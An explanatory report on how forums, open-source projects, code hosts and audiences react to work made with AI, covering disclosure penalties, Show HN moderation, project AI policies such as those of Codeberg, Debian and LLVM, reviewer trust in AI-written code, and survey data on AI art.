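Butler and colleagues expect the penalty for disclosing AI use to fade where AI use becomes normal. They read Schilke and Reimann as predicting that the penalty will persist, but Schilke and Reimann write in an article for the public that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

The penalty for admitting AI use may fade as more people use AI. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that once the tools are standard practice, observers will learn less from who uses them and pay more attention to what a colleague achieves with them. At a company where 98% of engineers generate code with AI, people learn little from hearing that one of them did so.

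But elsewhere, people have been judged worse for admitting AI use even though it is widespread. In Atlassian's survey, 94% of workers had used AI at work. In a separate experiment that spring, the company showed 961 American office workers the same email summarising a business proposal, sometimes with a note saying that its author had used AI. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the author for an important project if they saw the note. Atlassian also reports that they rated the author as "10x lazier", but the difference may be smaller than that suggests, since a rise from 2% to 20% in the share of people calling somebody lazy would be tenfold.

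Atlassian found that the laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants whose own teams celebrated AI use. This suggests that approval matters more than use alone, which would explain why Microsoft's engineers were so relaxed. However, Atlassian sells software to workplaces and has an interest in companies embracing AI. It also did not assign participants to teams, so the result could have another explanation. Teams that celebrate AI are concentrated in technology, where the tools may work better for the tasks people do.

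People may also judge disclosure more harshly when it is unusual. Atlassian's experiment compared an email that included the note with one that did not mention AI, so the author who disclosed had volunteered something unusual. In Butler's experiment, every commit message stated whether AI had helped, which made the disclosure look routine. Schilke and Reimann's finding that mandatory disclosure also reduces trust counts against this explanation, but their participants may not have been used to seeing such statements on everything they read.

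Even if people no longer mind someone admitting to AI use, they can still care how much of the work the AI did. In Nakano's study, readers marked authors down further as the AI's share grew, though many accepted a small share. In an office where everyone uses AI, an engineer may not be judged worse for letting it draft a function, but may still look incompetent if they can't explain the code.

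## How do programmers' forums react to projects built with AI?

Hacker News is a discussion site for programmers and startup founders, run by the investment firm Y Combinator. In late 2008 its users began putting "Show HN" at the start of a title when they posted something they had made, and in July 2014 the site gave these posts their own section. There had been about 24,000 of them by then, according to *Make Things and Show Them* (Ohanian, 2014), which describes the threads as places where makers found users and feedback, and where readers learned something.

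A new post starts with one point and gains another each time a reader votes for it. The site ranks posts partly by votes and age, so a new project has only a few hours to attract attention before newer ones push it down the page. In a long-standing list of tips, the site's lead moderator, dang, advises people to explain how they came to work on the project and what is different about it. He recommends personal stories and technical details, and warns that anything that reads like marketing puts readers off. People must also be able to try the project, so a fundraiser or a landing page doesn't qualify.

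The moderators also banned "gratuitous negativity" to protect makers, first on Show HN and later across the whole site. Y Combinator's *New Hacker News Guideline* explained that "new work and new ideas are fragile". A modest program could do well under these conditions if its maker had something interesting to say about it.

### More posts and fewer votes

In January 2026, people posted about 4,800 Show HNs, which are Hacker News posts where users share their own projects. That was a fifth of the number posted in all the years before the section opened. The developer Arthur Cnops collected the figures after his own project quickly dropped off the first page. In *Is Show HN Dead?*, Cnops (2026) reports that Show HNs made up 15.2% of all stories on the site that month, and that 37.2% of them never got past their first point, compared with 26.2% of other posts. Show HNs used to do better than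 other posts on this measure. The average Show HN received 3.1 comments and, at busy times, stayed on the section's first page for about 2.9 hours.

These figures don't show by themselves that readers dislike AI. Cnops counted every Show HN and did not record which ones AI had helped to make. The number of posts had also risen steeply, and readers have time to open only so many. Suppose that nine people used to open each new post, and that each had a 20% chance of voting for it. If the number of posts triples and the number of readers stays the same, only three people will open each one. The chance that nobody votes is then:

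before: 0.8⁹ = 13%

after: 0.8³ = 51%

In this example, the share of posts stuck at one point nearly quadruples, even though readers are as willing as before to vote for the posts they open. The numbers are invented, but the same effect must account for some of the real decline.

Some of it could also be because the projects are duller or more of their makers are newcomers. To test for dislike of AI, a researcher could compare posts with and without the visual signs of AI design that Krebs looked for, all made in the same hour by accounts of similar age. Someone would also have to rate the projects without knowing how they were built, to separate dislike of AI from dislike of dull projects.

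Not everyone agrees that AI projects are flooding Hacker News. In a thread where dang (2026) asked what to do about them, one user could remember only a handful that had reached the front page that week, then checked the newest Show HNs and found only two that looked AI-generated. Another user noted that the latest 30 had all been posted within two hours, which is a problem for readers whether or not AI wrote the code.

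### Dull projects and absent authors

Many of the Hacker News users who complain about these projects find them boring because the makers have not thought much about the problem, though they say they don't mind people programming with AI. One wrote that Show HN was once a chance to talk to somebody who had spent far longer on a problem than you had. Building a program used to take so much work that people without a real interest in the problem usually gave up. Another user compared talking to a vibe coder with talking to a senior manager instead of the engineer.

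The signalling account applies here too, except that readers want a good conversation rather than a reliable worker. One user who replied to dang argued that it now takes more work to find out whether a project is interesting than to generate one that looks interesting. The same user thought art forums had an easier choice, because most of their members agree that the skill and effort behind a picture are part of its value. Most Hacker News users think the value of software lies in what it does, so a ban on AI-generated programs is harder to justify there.

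Users also complain that the same kinds of projects keep appearing, such as screen recorders, newsletter tools and thin wrappers around a chatbot. If an AI can produce one of these from a short description, readers can generate their own instead of using the maker's. Readers also have little to learn from the code, since the maker may not have read it.

Some people, though, care about the hours themselves. One user told dang that the value of Show HN usually lay in the work and attention somebody had put into a project, rather than in the project itself. This user was willing to give time to people who had put in a lot of their own time, "not their tokens" (the units of text that AI companies charge for). That sounds more like the effort heuristic, although people also learn about a problem by spending time on it.

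Defenders of AI reply that people have always built things nobody needed. Long before AI, programmers copied profitable products, started from the same boilerplate and lost interest halfway. AI also lets people finish things they otherwise wouldn't have. One programmer who enjoys designing programming languages had written the first half of a compiler, the part that reads and checks code, 15 to 20 times. They found the second half so tedious that they had finished it only three or four times. With AI, they spent two weeks specifying a virtual machine to run their language and ended up with one that worked.

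Both sides may be right, because a program can be very useful to its maker and still be of no interest to 4,000 strangers. One user compared people who post every small tool they generate to new parents who show everyone pictures of their baby. These makers could keep using their tools without announcing them, but then other people might never find the few they would want.

### Do people know less about code that AI wrote?

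The complaint that makers haven't thought about their projects can be partly tested. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who programmed with ChatGPT with students who could use Google but not AI. The ChatGPT group performed better but retained less, and they felt that less of the code was theirs.

| | With ChatGPT (29 students) | Without AI (26 students) |
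|---|---|---|
| Average share of the submitted code they considered their own | 44.6% | 80.8% |
| Claimed to be the sole author | 7% | 50% |
| Named the tool as co-author or main author | 38% | – |

Only three of the 26 students without AI listed Google as a secondary author, and none went further than that. The share of code that students considered their own differed by about one standard deviation, which is a large gap.

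The lower retention supports the complaint. A maker who remembers little about the code will give a poor answer when a reader asks why the program stores notes the way it does. But the students were doing a task for an experiment, while people on Show HN choose their own projects. Our programmer may have been annoyed by note-taking programs for ten years before she asked an AI to write a better one. She could talk at length about why people lose their notes, even if she couldn't explain the code. Someone who wrote every line by hand from a tutorial might have nothing to say about notes.

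The ownership figures are weaker evidence. A student who says that 45% of the code is hers may be accurately reporting how much of it she typed. People can also understand code that they don't regard as their own, as professional programmers do when they take over someone else's project.

### Should makers have to share their prompts?

In February, dang (2026) proposed that anyone who posts a generated project should have to share the prompts. He argued that the prompts are the project's real source, and that the generated code is more like the machine code a compiler produces. Readers who get only the output have less to discuss. He said the moderators would probably introduce the rule unless they heard strong reasons not to.

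Several users gave reasons not to require makers to share their prompts. One said they never write one big prompt, but ask for small changes over dozens of sessions. Another said that a project with 175,000 lines of code might involve thousands of prompts to hundreds of AI agents, some of which pass their output to others. This user argued that nobody would learn much from reading all that, or be able to tell whether the maker had left anything out. A reader can run source code to check that it produces the program, but can't do the same with a chat log, partly because a language model may respond differently each time. The user compared the requirement to demanding a record of everything two engineers said to each other while they worked.

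A former patent examiner disagreed. The US patent office had required examiners to log every search they ran, often hundreds for one application, but its software produced most of the log automatically. AI tools could record prompts just as easily. The examiner had learned good search techniques from colleagues' logs, and believed that senior examiners used them to check the quality of junior examiners' work. The comparison is more convincing about how little work logging would be for makers than about how much readers would benefit, because senior examiners are paid to check other people's work, while Hacker News users would be reading strangers' prompts unpaid.

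About a week later, dang accepted the objections that no single prompt generates such a project, that the exchange with the AI is partly like a conversation between engineers, and that a full record would be too noisy to add much. But he did not want to exclude AI-generated projects. He wrote that some were good and that there was nothing wrong with more people being able to make and share things. He also thought it "foolish to fight the future" and saw no obvious way to keep the projects out.

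He asked users for other ideas. One suggested limiting each person to one Show HN a week, with a queue where experienced members would comment on each project and approve it before it appeared. Others wanted a separate section called "Vibe HN", or a rule that every project include an explanation written by a person. A programmer who has an AI work from written plans said he saves them with the code so that anyone can see why each feature exists. A plan is much shorter than a transcript, but an AI can write a plan too.

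Another user thought all of this missed the point, because extra documents would not make projects interesting again if they had once impressed people but now take little effort. The user also argued that if readers had to dig through transcripts to find out whether something was worth their time, the site would already have failed.

### Newcomers and AI prose

The moderators settled on measures that don't depend on how people wrote their code. By 9 March, dang was discussing ways to limit Show HNs in a thread with more than 600 votes that asked the site to restrict new accounts, according to Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026). Some newcomers who tried to post a project then got a message saying that the site was temporarily restricting Show HNs because of a huge influx, mostly from people who didn't yet know the site or its culture. The message invited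 them to join in the discussions first. When a user asked for the exact conditions, dang preferred not to give details, because they would end up in a guide to promoting projects on Hacker News.

This limit probably reduces the number of low-effort projects, but it can also stop a new member who spent a year writing a program by hand. A regular can still post something an AI wrote over the weekend. Newcomers on the freelancing site had a similar problem.

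In the same month, the site's guidelines gained a rule against posting comments that an AI had written or edited. On 28 March dang added similar advice to his tips for Show HN. He told people to write their text by hand and not to use a language model even to "spruce it up", because the community was "super fussy about this right now". He said the moderators, whose rules cover AI prose but not AI code, don't object to language models in general and "use them heavily" themselves.

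Users gave a fairly consistent reason for the distinction. A comment used to take longer to write than to read, so a reader could assume that the writer thought it was worth the effort. AI has reversed this, and some people now find it disrespectful to receive a long comment that took its sender ten seconds. If the AI has only expanded a short thought into four paragraphs, they would rather read the short thought. One user replied that hardly anyone would read their tangled thoughts without AI editing, but several others said they would much prefer the unedited version.

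Another reason to treat code and comments differently is that anyone can run a program to see whether it works, whoever wrote it. A comment such as "I used this database for three years and it kept losing data" is worth reading only if a person really had that experience, which the reader usually can't check.

The forum of NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, has similar rules. Members may link to projects that a language model largely wrote if they disclose this in the post, but they must write the post themselves. NixOS's *Discourse LLM Policy* makes an exception for translation if the writer names the tool, and also asks for the original text. Without this exception, the ban on AI prose would shut out people who know a lot about software but little English.

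### Bans on talk, and bans on projects

In April 2026, the moderators of r/programming, a Reddit forum with 6.9 million members, banned posts about large language models for a trial period of two to four weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit*. The ban covered news about models, guides to building them and questions about whether AI would take programmers' jobs, but not technical posts about other kinds of machine learning. The forum had already banned text written by language models. The new rule also banned essays about AI coding tools written entirely by people, even thoughtful ones.

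The moderators believed that members were not interested in these posts. One Hacker News user objected that Reddit members vote, so the posts could only have become prominent if people liked them. Others replied that Reddit's ranking also counts comments, and shows people new posts before many members have voted. A post that starts an argument can therefore spread widely even if most readers don't want to see it.

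The forum for the programming language Go took a different approach in June 2025. One of its moderators explained why in *AI and Programming Language Communities*. Far more people want help or feedback than are willing to give it, so such forums have always expected people to put some work into a question before asking it. AI makes it much easier to ask for attention but doesn't increase the number of people willing to give it. The moderator can't just tell the volunteers to be patient, because they will get annoyed and leave, and then nobody will get help.

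The Go moderators therefore asked people to state what they want from a post and how much AI they used, and not to present goals as results, for example by calling a two-day-old database reliable and robust. They may remove projects that are "just 'vibe coded'" and have no human contribution. The moderator explained that this was because AI had become good at programming, not because it was bad at it. In the moderator's view, a new caching library (code that stores frequently used data for quick access) is no longer much of an achievement if anyone can have one.

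The Handmade Network, whose members like to write software with a close understanding of what the computer is doing, has the most carefully argued restrictions. Its *AI Policy*, last updated on 6 September 2026, bans vibe coding, so members must at least read their code. Members may not post AI-generated prose, and makers must disclose how they used AI in every project on the website. The showcase channel on the network's chat server accepts only material with no AI-generated code, even in tests and build scripts.

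The policy makes exceptions for using AI to search for information, find bugs or generate tables that would come out the same if a person typed them. The showcase rule covers only the part on display, so somebody who used AI elsewhere in a project can still show a piece they wrote by hand. Beginners may use AI to get oriented, but the network encourages them to ask people instead.

In announcing its rules, the Handmade Network accepts that members might find some fully vibe-coded programs useful and pleasant, and that the rules will exclude some good projects. It compares these with excellent games made in Unity, a ready-made game engine, which are not "Handmade" either. Members go to the showcase for inspiration, and they want to know that a person who cares about programming did the work. The rules therefore protect authenticity and impressiveness rather than quality. Other forums could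 avoid many arguments by being equally clear about which of these they are judging.

The Reddit forum r/opensource went much further in October 2026, when its moderators banned projects made with AI help, projects that use AI, and projects meant for AI (Zorz, 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*). A project must also be at least a year old and have an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. Because the moderators couldn't tell AI translation from AI writing, they told people who don't speak English to find another forum. Anyone who asks them for an exception after trying to post gets a permanent ban.

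These rules exclude a lot of work that has nothing to do with AI. One package that a member had maintained for nine years without AI, and that more than 300 people had bookmarked on GitHub, no longer qualified because it had only one contributor. More than a dozen people asked whether the ban now covered Linux, since its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it. Another moderator publicly disagreed with the language rule, and the moderator who announced the ban conceded that there was no objective way to apply it. The moderators soon promised to revisit the rules but had not resolved the problem by 27 October, according to *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026).

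Suppose our programmer wants to show her note-taking program on four of these forums. She worked on it alone for a year, wrote it in Go, has an old account on each forum and describes the program in her own words. The reaction depends as much on the forum as on what she did.

| Forum | She wrote the code by hand | AI wrote the code and she reviewed it | AI wrote the code and she never read it |
|---|---|---|---|
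| Show HN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go forum (2025 rules) | Yes | Yes, if she says how much AI she used | Moderators may remove it |
| Handmade showcase | Yes | No, but other channels allow it | No, and nor does any other channel |
| r/opensource (October 2026 rules) | No, because she worked alone | No | No |

### A friendlier picture from 2025

*Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict these complaints. The researchers collected 2,195 Hacker News stories, posted between May 2022 and May 2024, about AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They used a language model to classify 4,476 direct replies as positive, negative or neutral about AI. Most were neutral, and positive replies outnumbered negative ones throughout the two years.

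But these projects were about AI and had not necessarily been built with it. The researchers selected stories with words such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" or "chatbot" in the title. One was a browser extension that used ChatGPT to summarise articles, and a person could easily have written its code by hand. A note-taking program written entirely by AI would have been left out unless its title mentioned AI. The period also ended before people could get a whole working program from a short description as easily as they can now, so hardly any of the replies can have been reactions to vibe coding.

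The researchers also excluded "dead" stories, which moderators, spam filters or users' complaints have removed from normal view, so the sample leaves out some of the least welcome posts. They found that the mix of sentiment differed significantly between the AI stories and 22,455 others, but their test doesn't show which mix was friendlier.

They also found that projects gained more stars (GitHub's bookmarks), copies and contributors in the month after a post than in the month before. The analysis covered 163 projects that were at least six months old. The posts probably caused some of the increase, but people often announce a project just after improving it, and the improvements would have attracted more users anyway.

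### AI-built projects that people liked

The users who replied to dang mentioned some AI-built projects that had done well. The one who doubted that there was a flood said that recently popular projects included a clone of the mathematics program Mathematica and an emulator of the ZX Spectrum, a 1980s home computer. Another, who was sceptical of AI and worked at a company that was cautious about it, called a clone of Wine impressive. Wine lets people run Windows programs on other systems, and copying it means reproducing many details of how Windows behaves.

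These are only a few examples, and nobody has compared them systematically with the projects that failed. But they are all much harder to build than a newsletter tool. Readers can also judge them against an outside standard, such as whether an emulator runs the old games, without having to trust the maker.

A smaller project, a vibe-coded tool called memento, saves a cleaned-up copy of the conversation with the AI for each change to a program. It stores the copies separately from the ordinary record of changes, so people who don't want them never see them. The project got attention because it raised the question of whether anyone should keep such conversations. Commenters argued about this in the same thread where dang asked his question about the future of Show HN.

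Some users say they would happily read about AI-built projects if the makers described how they had worked. One wrote that the interesting part is the session, including the false starts, because readers can learn about the problem along with the maker. Another was holding back a finished project until they had written up how they made it, since they thought few people would be interested otherwise. The sceptic who admired the Wine clone also wanted to know how other people were getting such good results, because their own company had found AI not very good at writing software for embedded devices.

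## Why do code hosts and open-source projects restrict AI-written work?

A program can burden for years the people who store it or build on it, while a dull forum post takes up a few minutes of each reader's time. Code hosts, of which GitHub is the best known, store the files of software projects, including earlier versions, and often run automatic tests on them. An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to use and change. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which outside changes to accept and have to fix whatever those changes later break.

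AI has made code changes much quicker to write, but somebody still has to review them. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, describe review as an investment. Before AI, a stranger's pull request was a sign of interest, much as a well-tailored letter was on the freelancing site. Maintainers might spend more time correcting it than the change itself was worth, because its author could become a regular contributor.

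Suppose that a review takes two hours, that 30% of newcomers' changes are usable, and that a usable change is worth four hours of the maintainers' time. One newcomer in 20 becomes a regular contributor, who is worth another 40 hours. The average return on a review is:

0.30 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.2 hours

Now suppose that newcomers paste the reviewer's comments into a chatbot, and only one in 100 learns enough to become a regular:

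0.30 × 4 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.6 hours

The code is as good as before, but reviewing it now takes more effort than the code is worth. The numbers in this example are invented, but the maintainers of the game engine Godot describe the same problem. They already had too few reviewers, and they find it demoralising to write advice for a newcomer when it will only be fed into a machine.

### Who has restricted what

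In July 2026 the members of Codeberg, a nonprofit code host, voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to ban projects that "mostly consist" of AI-written code. About half of the active members took part. The new clause cites unclear copyright and the risk of harmful code. Borisov notes in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* that the clause makes no exception for code that a person has since reviewed.

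Codeberg's informal guidelines are more lenient than the clause. Moderators are unlikely to act against projects that have an active community or a long history from before AI, and they will probably tolerate small experiments and personal scripts. They are less likely to welcome projects that AI agents create on their own, or projects that use far more storage and testing than their few developers could have needed if they wrote the code by hand. A small note-taking program written by an AI would probably stay online even though it breaks the clause.

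SourceHut, another code host, went further. For projects created from 10 September, its terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots) or other generative AI. The ban covers code, artwork, bug tickets and emails, even if AI only assisted. It also covers software with generative AI features, whoever wrote it. Users may still ask an AI privately to review their code or look for security holes, though the staff discourage this. Because the ban applies only to "original" content, people can keep copies of outside projects such as the Linux kernel, which accepts AI-assisted code. Older projects can stay if their future work doesn't use AI.

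Godot's maintainers announced a policy that requires contributors to write all substantial code themselves. They may use AI for menial jobs, such as completing a line or finding and replacing text, if they disclose it. They may not use it to write messages to other people, except to translate their own words. Anyone who submits vibe-coded work gets an automatic ban. People with three or fewer accepted pull requests also need permission before they propose a new feature, whether or not they use AI.

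About a thousand developers can vote in Debian, a free operating system. In August they ranked eight proposals on AI, along with "none of the above". The winner had to beat every other option in a one-to-one comparison. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the tallies.

| Option | For and against, compared with "none of the above" | Votes for Option 5 over this option |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban all AI-assisted contributions | 144–257 | 287–115 |
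| 2. Allow them on conditions, including disclosure | 267–139 | 203–148 |
| 3. Reject AI as far as practical | 176–230 | 272–127 |
| 4. Accept AI in Debian's own work, marked as such | 259–146 | 232–115 |
| 5. Responsible use, with disclosure encouraged | 281–126 | Winner |
| 6. Encourage people to avoid AI where practical | 276–133 | 210–130 |
| 7. Ban AI output, but allow AI for research and analysis | 213–192 | 251–139 |
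| 8. Discourage AI because of climate damage | 225–176 | 244–154 |

Option 5 neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Under it, contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and they remain responsible for it. The ban in Option 1 needed three votes in favour for every vote against because it would have changed Debian's founding principles. It did not get even a simple majority.

Many voters still had reservations about AI. More of them preferred Option 7, a narrower ban, to "none of the above" than the reverse. Even Option 1 would have left plenty of AI-written code in Debian, because it covered only what Debian's own contributors add, not the thousands of programs the system includes from other projects.

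### Accepting AI code on conditions

Outright bans are unusual. Of the 281 AI policies that Hora and colleagues collected, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds require a high level of human involvement, and nearly half require contributors to disclose AI use. Most projects may not have a policy, since the researchers found policies in only 245 of 2,000 popular GitHub projects.

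The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-assisted code. Every change needs a signature certifying that the contributor has the right to submit it. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a person can give that signature, and whoever signs must review all the AI's code and take full responsibility for it. If an AI finds a bug that isn't trivial, it must try to reproduce the bug, write a fix and test it. It must also state what it could not check, and a person must submit the result.

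The maintainers of LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, also let people use any tool they like. Contributors must read everything the AI produced before asking anyone else to, answer questions about it, and label work that contains a substantial amount of AI-generated content. They may not let an AI agent post without a person's approval. They also may not use AI on easy bugs marked "good first issue", which the maintainers set aside for newcomers to learn from.

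LLVM's maintainers generally expect a contribution to be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. They can mark work that fails this test as "extractive" so that other reviewers know not to prioritize it. One participant in the forum thread *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* thought this didn't protect reviewers enough. They wanted to ban all AI use beyond light uses such as code completion, arguing that most LLVM reviewers give up their evenings and weekends.

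### Which objections would survive excellent code?

Robles and German examined the AI policies of 209 projects, 42 of which ban AI contributions. They chose the projects for variety, so the sample shows why projects ban AI but not how common bans are. A project could give several reasons for its ban.

| Reason | Share of the 42 bans | If the AI's code were excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 81% | Weaker, but reviewers would still have to check it |
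| Quality | 79% | Gone |
| Copyright | 57% | Unchanged |
| Accountability, in the form of a legal signature | 36% | Unchanged |
| Community trust and culture | 36% | Unchanged |
| Teaching new contributors | About a third | Unchanged |
| Ethics | 19% | Unchanged |
| Hosting costs | Not counted, since mainly code hosts pay them | Unchanged |

Robles and German sorted 42 bans by their main reason: quality and the resulting maintenance burden for 18 projects, legal uncertainty for 16 and ethics for 8. Only the objection about quality is purely a judgement of merit, so better AI code would not remove the main reason for the other 24 bans.

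Excellent code would make reviewing more worthwhile. In the example above, if 90% of changes were usable, the average return would rise to 4.0 hours even if few newcomers became regulars. But a reviewer can't tell whether a change is excellent without checking it, and the number of changes could still grow faster than the number of reviewers. Some maintainers save time by trusting people they know. Five of the 209 projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, exempt trusted contributors from their AI rules. A maintainer could therefore submit an AI-written change that the project would refuse from a stranger.

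Accountability also matters, even when the code is good, because somebody has to adapt it when the rest of the program changes. Godot's maintainers write that an AI cannot take responsibility, and that they can't trust people who rely heavily on AI to understand their code well enough to fix it.

The copyright objection is that AI-written code may belong to somebody else or to nobody. An AI may reproduce another person's code, and the contributor may not recognise it. The US Copyright Office also refuses protection for purely AI-generated material. That is a particular problem for copyleft projects, which require people who share a modified version to offer it on the same terms, because nobody can enforce those terms on code that nobody owns. Codeberg also complains of "license laundering", in which people use AI to regenerate copyleft code without its obligations. Improving the quality of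 AI-written code could not settle these issues, though court rulings could settle some of them.

Codeberg runs on donations, and a type of drive it bought for €700 some years ago now costs €3,700. It objects to hosting projects that have one developer and almost no users but take up as much storage and testing as some of its largest community projects. This objection applies equally to programs that work perfectly. Codeberg also blames AI companies' web crawlers for overloading its servers, but banning AI-written projects won't stop the crawlers.

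SourceHut's staff list similar problems, but say their decision is "more about politics and ethics than anything else". Their biggest concern is the climate, followed by the treatment of workers and the concentration of wealth and power. They accept that AI finds real security bugs and that many programmers get good results with it. Someone with these objections might worry more about excellent AI code than poor AI code, because better results would lead more people to use the tools.

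Other projects restrict AI-written work to protect a kind of community. The maintainer of XScreenSaver, a collection of screen savers, refuses AI contributions because the project is "art by humans for humans". Like the Handmade Network's showcase rule, this restriction is about authenticity, so even an excellent AI-written screen saver would violate it.

### When nobody can say why the code is there

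A contributor who submits AI-written code may not know what a strange line is for when a reviewer asks. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues studied this complaint in 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads drawn at random from a much larger collection. They used a language model to pick out and label the opinions, then worked out by hand how the claims fitted together.

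Practitioners describe three effects of "code opacity", the difficulty of telling what AI-written code is meant to do. Reviews take longer because reviewers have to reconstruct the code's purpose. Reviewers catch fewer mistakes because it is hard to judge whether code is wrong without knowing its purpose. The work also tires them, which makes their next review worse. AI code also tends to look clean and professional, so reviewers may check it less carefully.

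These are opinions, not measurements. The people who write publicly about AI tools include many early adopters and vendors, and an AI may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues present their account as a theory for others to test. Opaque code is also an old problem, since programmers often inherit code from people who left years ago. A contributor who passes Willison's test can explain the code even if an AI wrote it, which is why the conditional policies require contributors to understand their code. All 34 projects that Robles and German classed as regulating AI, rather than banning or simply permitting it, have this requirement.

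Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom trusted AI-authored pull requests less. They also asked respondents to choose one main reason for approving a change and the two most useful kinds of evidence a contributor could supply in advance.

| | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| **Main reason to approve** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
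| **Most useful in advance** | | |
| A clear statement of purpose and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| A summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| A statement that the contributor can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests on AI-authored changes (65.0% compared with 52.1%), but less likely to accept the tests as sufficient. This makes sense if the same AI wrote the code and the tests, because both can contain the same misunderstanding. The lower figure for a statement of purpose is harder to interpret. Respondents may have suspected that an AI would write the statement too, or they may have used their two choices on other things.

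A disclosure label alone would not provide most of this evidence. When deciding how far to trust an AI-authored change, 57.5% of respondents considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. These answers may overstate how much reviewers weigh such factors in practice, since the label in Singh's code-review experiment had no clear effect on reviewers' decisions.

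### The case against bans

The programmer Armin Ronacher, who wants GitHub to have strong competitors, is one of Codeberg's critics. In *Codeberg Divides* (2026), he writes that he could not assign authorship percentages to his own recent projects. He therefore thinks a rule about projects that "mostly" consist of AI-written code is vague, and he expects it to be hard to enforce.

Suppose an AI writes 10,000 lines of a note-taking program, and the programmer deletes 6,000 of them and replaces another 2,000 with her own. Half of the finished program's 4,000 lines are hers, but counting the deleted lines, the AI wrote 10,000 of 12,000, or 83%. Whether the program is "mostly" AI-written depends on whether Codeberg's moderators count the deleted lines, and they can't determine from either figure who designed it.

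Ronacher would prefer a clear ban on all AI use, or rules aimed directly at spam and wasted resources if those are the real problem. Limiting storage and testing for each project would control Codeberg's costs without anyone asking who wrote the code. But it would not satisfy members who object to filling the site with programs that nobody else will use or maintain. Ronacher also argues that a host should be predictable and reasonably neutral because people already depend on it, and that a majority vote doesn't make a decision good for those users.

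SourceHut's wider ban avoids the problem of percentages, but it is no easier to enforce. Neither host will scan projects for AI code. SourceHut relies on people's honesty and will suspend the accounts of anyone it catches lying. During Debian's vote, the text of Option 4 described a ban as "counter-productive and unenforceable", while supporters of Option 1 called their proposed ban a statement of intent and trusted developers to follow it.

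A ban that relies on contributors to admit they used AI forces out the honest ones and lets those who hide it stay. Codeberg reports that some people already tell their AI tools to disguise their traces, and that others wrongly accuse contributors who did the work themselves. A ban gives people who hide their AI use another reason to do so and makes a false accusation more damaging.

Disclosure rules are hard to enforce too. Under the Linux kernel's rules, changes made with AI should carry an "Assisted-by" tag, but the developer Jonathan Corbet (2026) noted in July that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting changes. Corbet had proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming the model gave AI companies free advertising. A commenter whose view is summarised in the LLVM thread also objected that disclosure encourages people to think of the code as the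 AI's and leave its mistakes to the reviewers.

A ban on AI-written work gives maintainers a quick reason to close an obviously careless pull request, even if the ban misses many cases. But they can get much of that benefit without a ban. LLVM's maintainers use a standard reply to ask the contributor to justify reviewing the work, and they can lock the discussion if the contributor does not improve the work.

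Bans also exclude useful work. According to Debian's winning proposal, AI can free volunteers to spend more of their limited time on jobs that need expertise and judgement. Robles and German add that AI helps some people take part when language or technical barriers would otherwise stop them.

Some maintainers have written narrower rules based on how easily they can check the work. DuckDB, a database, is the only one of the 209 projects whose policy explicitly separates bug fixes from new features. Reviewers can test whether a fix produces the correct result, but they also have to judge the design of a new feature. The maintainers of NumPy and SciPy, two libraries for scientific computing, accept AI-written code if contributors disclose it, but not AI-written bug reports. Tests can catch faulty code, but maintainers can't tell that a reported bug doesn't exist until they have spent time trying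 to reproduce it.

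## Do players, listeners and buyers avoid work made with AI?

Most people who play games, stream songs or buy pictures have a say in how AI is used only through the works they choose. Their choices often differ from what they tell pollsters.

### What people say

Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* describes a survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. The pollsters asked them to imagine seeing a painting they really liked and later finding out that AI had made it. Asked whether they would then like the painting more, like it less or not change their views, 49% said they would like it less and 48% said their views would not change. For a song, 38% said they would like it less and 58% said their views would not change.

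People who answer the survey question are, in effect, predicting how much an AI label would change their own reaction. In experiments, the label's average effect on liking is small, but that doesn't contradict the survey. If half of viewers lower their rating by 0.4 points and the other half don't change theirs, the average falls by only 0.2. The question also doesn't cover money. Someone who likes a song a little less may still leave it on their playlist.

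People objected more to AI in other kinds of writing. Learning that AI had helped write a speech they liked would make 71% think less of the politician who gave it, and 56% would feel more negative about a news article that AI had written. Voters and newspaper readers rely on somebody to mean what the text says, but people can enjoy a song whether or not anybody meant it.

Young adults reacted most negatively. Among people under 30, 66% said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. Generation Z also stood out in an Angus Reid Forum USA survey of 1,007 adults, who may not represent the whole population. In that survey, 71% of Generation Z preferred artists not to use AI, compared with 55% of all respondents.

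De Rooij's meta-analysis found a stronger bias among older participants, the opposite of the survey result. The experiments it covers ended in 2024, so young people may have become more opposed to AI art since then. It is also possible that young people disapprove of AI art on principle but react less to a label when they look at a picture. Nobody seems to have given the same people both the survey question and a label experiment, which would show whether the two measures agree.

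The Pew Research Center's newer survey on AI, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (February 2026), found that 24% of American adults use chatbots to create or edit images or videos. Among chatbot users, 43% thought the tools helped their creativity and 22% thought they hurt it. The survey did not cover opinions of AI art.

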